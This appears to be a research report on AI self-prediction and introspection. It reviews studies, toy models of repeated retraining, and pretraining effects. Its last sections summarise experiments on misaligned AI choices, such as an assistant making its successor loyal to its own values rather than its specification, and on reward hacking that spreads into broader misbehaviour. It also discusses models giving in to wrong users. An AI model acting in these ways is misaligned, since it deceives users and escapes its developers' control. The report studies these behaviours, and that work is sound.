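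Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with equal or less computation. They asked models to judge their own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Models also judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Song and colleagues accept Binder's fine-tuned models as evidence of privileged access, so their result shows only that models don't have such access to everything about themselves.

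Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a different objection. They think introspection requires more than privileged access, because the model must also represent something *about* its own internal states. Binder's models might simply have worked out the reply they would give and then read off its second letter. Binder and colleagues had already suggested this explanation, which they call self-simulation.

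This objection doesn't matter much for forecasting. A diner who predicts her order by imagining the menu and choosing from it has a good forecast, whether or not she has examined her own mind. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on stories and reviews, since a model asked for an immediate answer would have to work out a long text internally before it could name a character in it.

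Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested access to internal states more directly, by inserting into the model's internal computation a pattern of activity that represents a concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the same test on those models, but they found that four openly available ones often mistook an odd prompt for tampering. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without identifying its source. Recognising an inserted concept is also a very different task from predicting a choice.

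Other recent evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its later behaviour more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved even in settings they hadn't trained on, but Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the improvement came from introspection. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also improved self-prediction in three families of models, without clear signs that the gains came from introspection. They also show that strong models can make simple errors when predicting their own behaviour. After a short misleading statement was added to a mathematics problem, GPT-5.5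 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked, both models predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answers.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the models have to predict. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on four models. Llama's accuracy on questions about single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single reply is already represented in the computation that produces it, so training only has to connect that information to the answer, whereas a rate across hundreds of situations isn't represented in any one computation, so the model can only memorise it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. Training can give a model an advantage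 in predicting its next short reply, but there is only weak evidence that any model has an advantage in predicting its general tendencies.

### Predicting where one's own reasoning will end

The forecasts discussed in most of this report come before deliberation and concern the choice that follows it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested something close to this. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. For each dilemma they obtained

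- the probabilities a model gave to the two options after reasoning step by step, averaged over ten runs,
- the probabilities it gave when it had to answer at once,
- the probabilities it gave when it had to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning.

They compared these using *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities stands in for another. It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning. If it had predicted 0.7 and its immediate answer was 0.4, the divergence from the reasoned answer is

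0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.03

for the prediction, and about 0.33 for the immediate answer. (These numbers are invented.) In GPT-5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. The model could therefore partly foresee where its reasoning would take it, even when its first reaction was different.

These results don't conflict with Skyrms's proof that only an agent certain of taking a ratifiable option can work out in advance where its deliberation will lead. The models' predictions were far from certain, and in most ethical dilemmas the prediction doesn't affect which option is better. A version of Death in Damascus, where it does, would be a harder test.

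Something other than self-knowledge may also explain why the predictions were better. Naphade and colleagues looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this produces a broader and more careful analysis. If so, asking a model to predict its considered view may work partly by prompting it to consider the dilemma more carefully. A useful check would be to ask the same model how a careful reasoner in general would decide, as Blandfort and Pawar did with their question about AI agents. However, Naphade and colleagues also report that, across all their tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

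The prediction would also be easy if the model had already made its choice before reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often tell from a model's internal activity whether it would use a software tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning.

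Other decisions form later. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents' preferred actions changed 6.0 times on average during reasoning before settling, typically about halfway through. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model that had to decide whether to intervene showed little sign of its decision until near the end of its reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a case in which the final answer was undetectable sixteen words or word-pieces before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but easily detectable one before. Even a clear internal signal might therefore show only which word is coming next, rather than a decision.

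If a model writes its forecast down before it chooses, the forecast may also affect the choice. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn, as if the model had said it, and then asked a different question. The inserted answer shifted the model's next answer, and the direction and size of the shift depended on the model and the pair of questions. A written forecast isn't quite the same as an answer to another question, but it seems likely to have some effect too. If a developer asks for a forecast and then lets the same conversation continue, the model may choose differently than it would have without being asked.

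### Training changes what the model is trained to predict

The obvious remedy for poor self-reports is to train a model on a record of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using yes-or-no questions about 151 categories of behaviour. They wanted to teach something that differs between models, so they measured how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Each training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer came from its record.

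They then measured each model's behaviour again, using 40 categories they had kept out of training. The middle columns of this table are correlations.

| Model | Forecast and behaviour, before training | New forecast and new behaviour | New forecast and old behaviour | Size of the change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
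| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but their behaviour also changed. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's forecasts partly describe how it behaved before training. This fits Qwen best, because its forecasts match its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. It fits Llama less well, because Llama's forecasts match its new behaviour much better than the record of old behaviour it was trained on, even though its behaviour changed the most. Perhaps training moved the forecasts and the behaviour in the same direction, since both depend on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

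Training can also improve a model's forecasts of its own behaviour by making that behaviour easier to predict. After training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour on a test of demographic bias rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge, and the gains didn't carry over consistently to other tests.

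A developer could measure the changed behaviour and train again. Blandfort and Pawar describe each round as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M)),

where M₀ is the original model and M is the latest version. A fixed point is a model that comes out of the round unchanged, so that what it learned about itself is still true. They ran only one round, so their experiment doesn't show whether repeated rounds would reach such a point. Zeng and colleagues avoid most of the extra measurement by taking their training answers from the original model, on the grounds that small updates leave most behaviour intact. Llama's result shows that this can't be taken for granted.

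### A toy model of repeated retraining

A toy model with invented numbers shows what could happen over many rounds. Let q be a model's forecast of how often it will give in to a user who is wrong, and suppose that training it to make this forecast causes it to give in at the rate

b = 0.2 + 0.5q.

Each round, the developer measures b, the rate at which the model gives in, and trains the model to forecast that rate. If the first forecast is 0, the model gives in at a rate of 0.2. After it is trained to forecast 0.2, the rate rises to 0.3, then to 0.35, 0.375 and so on. The rates approach 0.4, and the remaining distance halves each round. A forecast of 0.4 is accurate, because the model then gives in at a rate of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

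Now suppose the model reacts against its forecast, and strongly:

b = 1.1 − 1.2q,

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. A forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. But if the first forecast is 0.4, the measured rates are 0.62, 0.36, 0.67, 0.29, 0.75, 0.20, 0.86, 0.07, and then 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever. Each correction overshoots by more than the last error.

If the response is a straight line, its slope determines which of these happens. Retraining settles if the slope is between −1 and 1, because each round then shrinks the error. Smaller corrections can also make retraining settle. If each round moves the forecast only halfway to the measured rate, the second model's forecasts go from 0.4 to 0.51, 0.499 and 0.5001. Cautious steps had the same effect on the man in Damascus. If the response is a curve, several forecasts may be accurate, and the first forecast can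 determine which of them retraining reaches, as it did with the two boxes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They prove that retraining converges if the loss (the penalty for prediction errors) is well enough behaved and outcomes don't change too much when the predictor changes. For a single forecast judged by its squared error, as here, their condition is that the response slope lies between -1 and 1.

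They also describe an outcome that is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Bob, who defied every forecast the machine showed him, behaves this way. No forecast is stable in this case, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, describes methods that prevent large jumps between rounds, similar to the half-steps above.

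### Why an accurate forecast need not be a good one

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things a developer might aim for. Let θ stand for the predictor's settings, D(θ) for the outcomes that occur when people use it, and ℓ for the loss. A predictor θ\* is *stable* if no other predictor would do better on the outcomes that θ\* brings about:

E over D(θ\*) of ℓ(θ\*) ≤ E over D(θ\*) of ℓ(θ), for every θ.

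It is *optimal* if no other predictor would do better on the outcomes that the other predictor would itself bring about:

E over D(θ\*) of ℓ(θ\*) ≤ E over D(θ) of ℓ(θ), for every θ.

The goal of retraining is a stable predictor. In the first toy model, a forecast of 0.4 is stable because the model then gives in 40% of the time, and no other forecast fits that rate better. If q is the forecast and b is the rate at which the model gives in, the expected squared error for a single conversation is b(1 − b) + (q − b)², which is 0.24 when the forecast is 0.4. If the developer had kept the forecast at 0, the model would have given in 20% of the time, and the expected squared error would have been 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The error is lower even though a forecast of 0 is wrong about the rate, because that forecast makes the behaviour more predictable.

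Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictors lie close together when the loss is well behaved and the response to the prediction is weak. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that the two predictors can otherwise be far apart, and develop methods to search for the optimal one directly.

Both ideas concern errors of prediction, but a developer also cares about what the model does. A model that gives in 40% of the time and reports this accurately is twice as bad for its users as one that gives in 20% of the time. The accurate report still helps people decide whether to trust the model. In the toy model, though, training the language model to report accurately also doubles the rate at which it gives in, so the developer would do better to measure the behaviour from outside and not train the forecast.

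The agent who was sure of taking the box worth 60 would have been better off with a different accurate forecast. In the toy model, only one forecast is accurate, so the developer has to choose between accuracy and better behaviour.

### Can text about AI make itself true?

Models learn most of what they know in *pretraining*, when they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That text includes a lot about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive people. A model that has learned to expect AI assistants to deceive people may deceive people when it plays the assistant, because its forecast of what the assistant will do determines what it does.

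Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. They gave each version scenarios in which an AI assistant had two options, one of them *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the official specification or to the assistant's own values. The training data for two versions included about 1% artificial text, written to show AI systems behaving badly or well in such scenarios. The table's second column covers scenarios that matched this text, and the third covers scenarios for which they had written none.

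| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, and adding good examples helped far more. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding stories with bad examples made no difference in scenarios the stories didn't cover. After the further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, the version with bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, and the version with good examples still did best. The tests were multiple-choice questions, which directly measure what the model predicts an assistant would choose, so they don't show how a model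 would behave over a long task.

Studies disagree about how far training on documents can limit the effects of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the marking. A model that learns to cheat like this sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, perhaps because it has learned to play a bad character. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers at Anthropic stopped this in 2025 by training a model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that similar documents failed to prevent the misbehaviour, although they did change the model's answers, which defended reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour even when challenged in debate. It worked much better to use prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable during the training in which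 the model learned to cheat. This kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.
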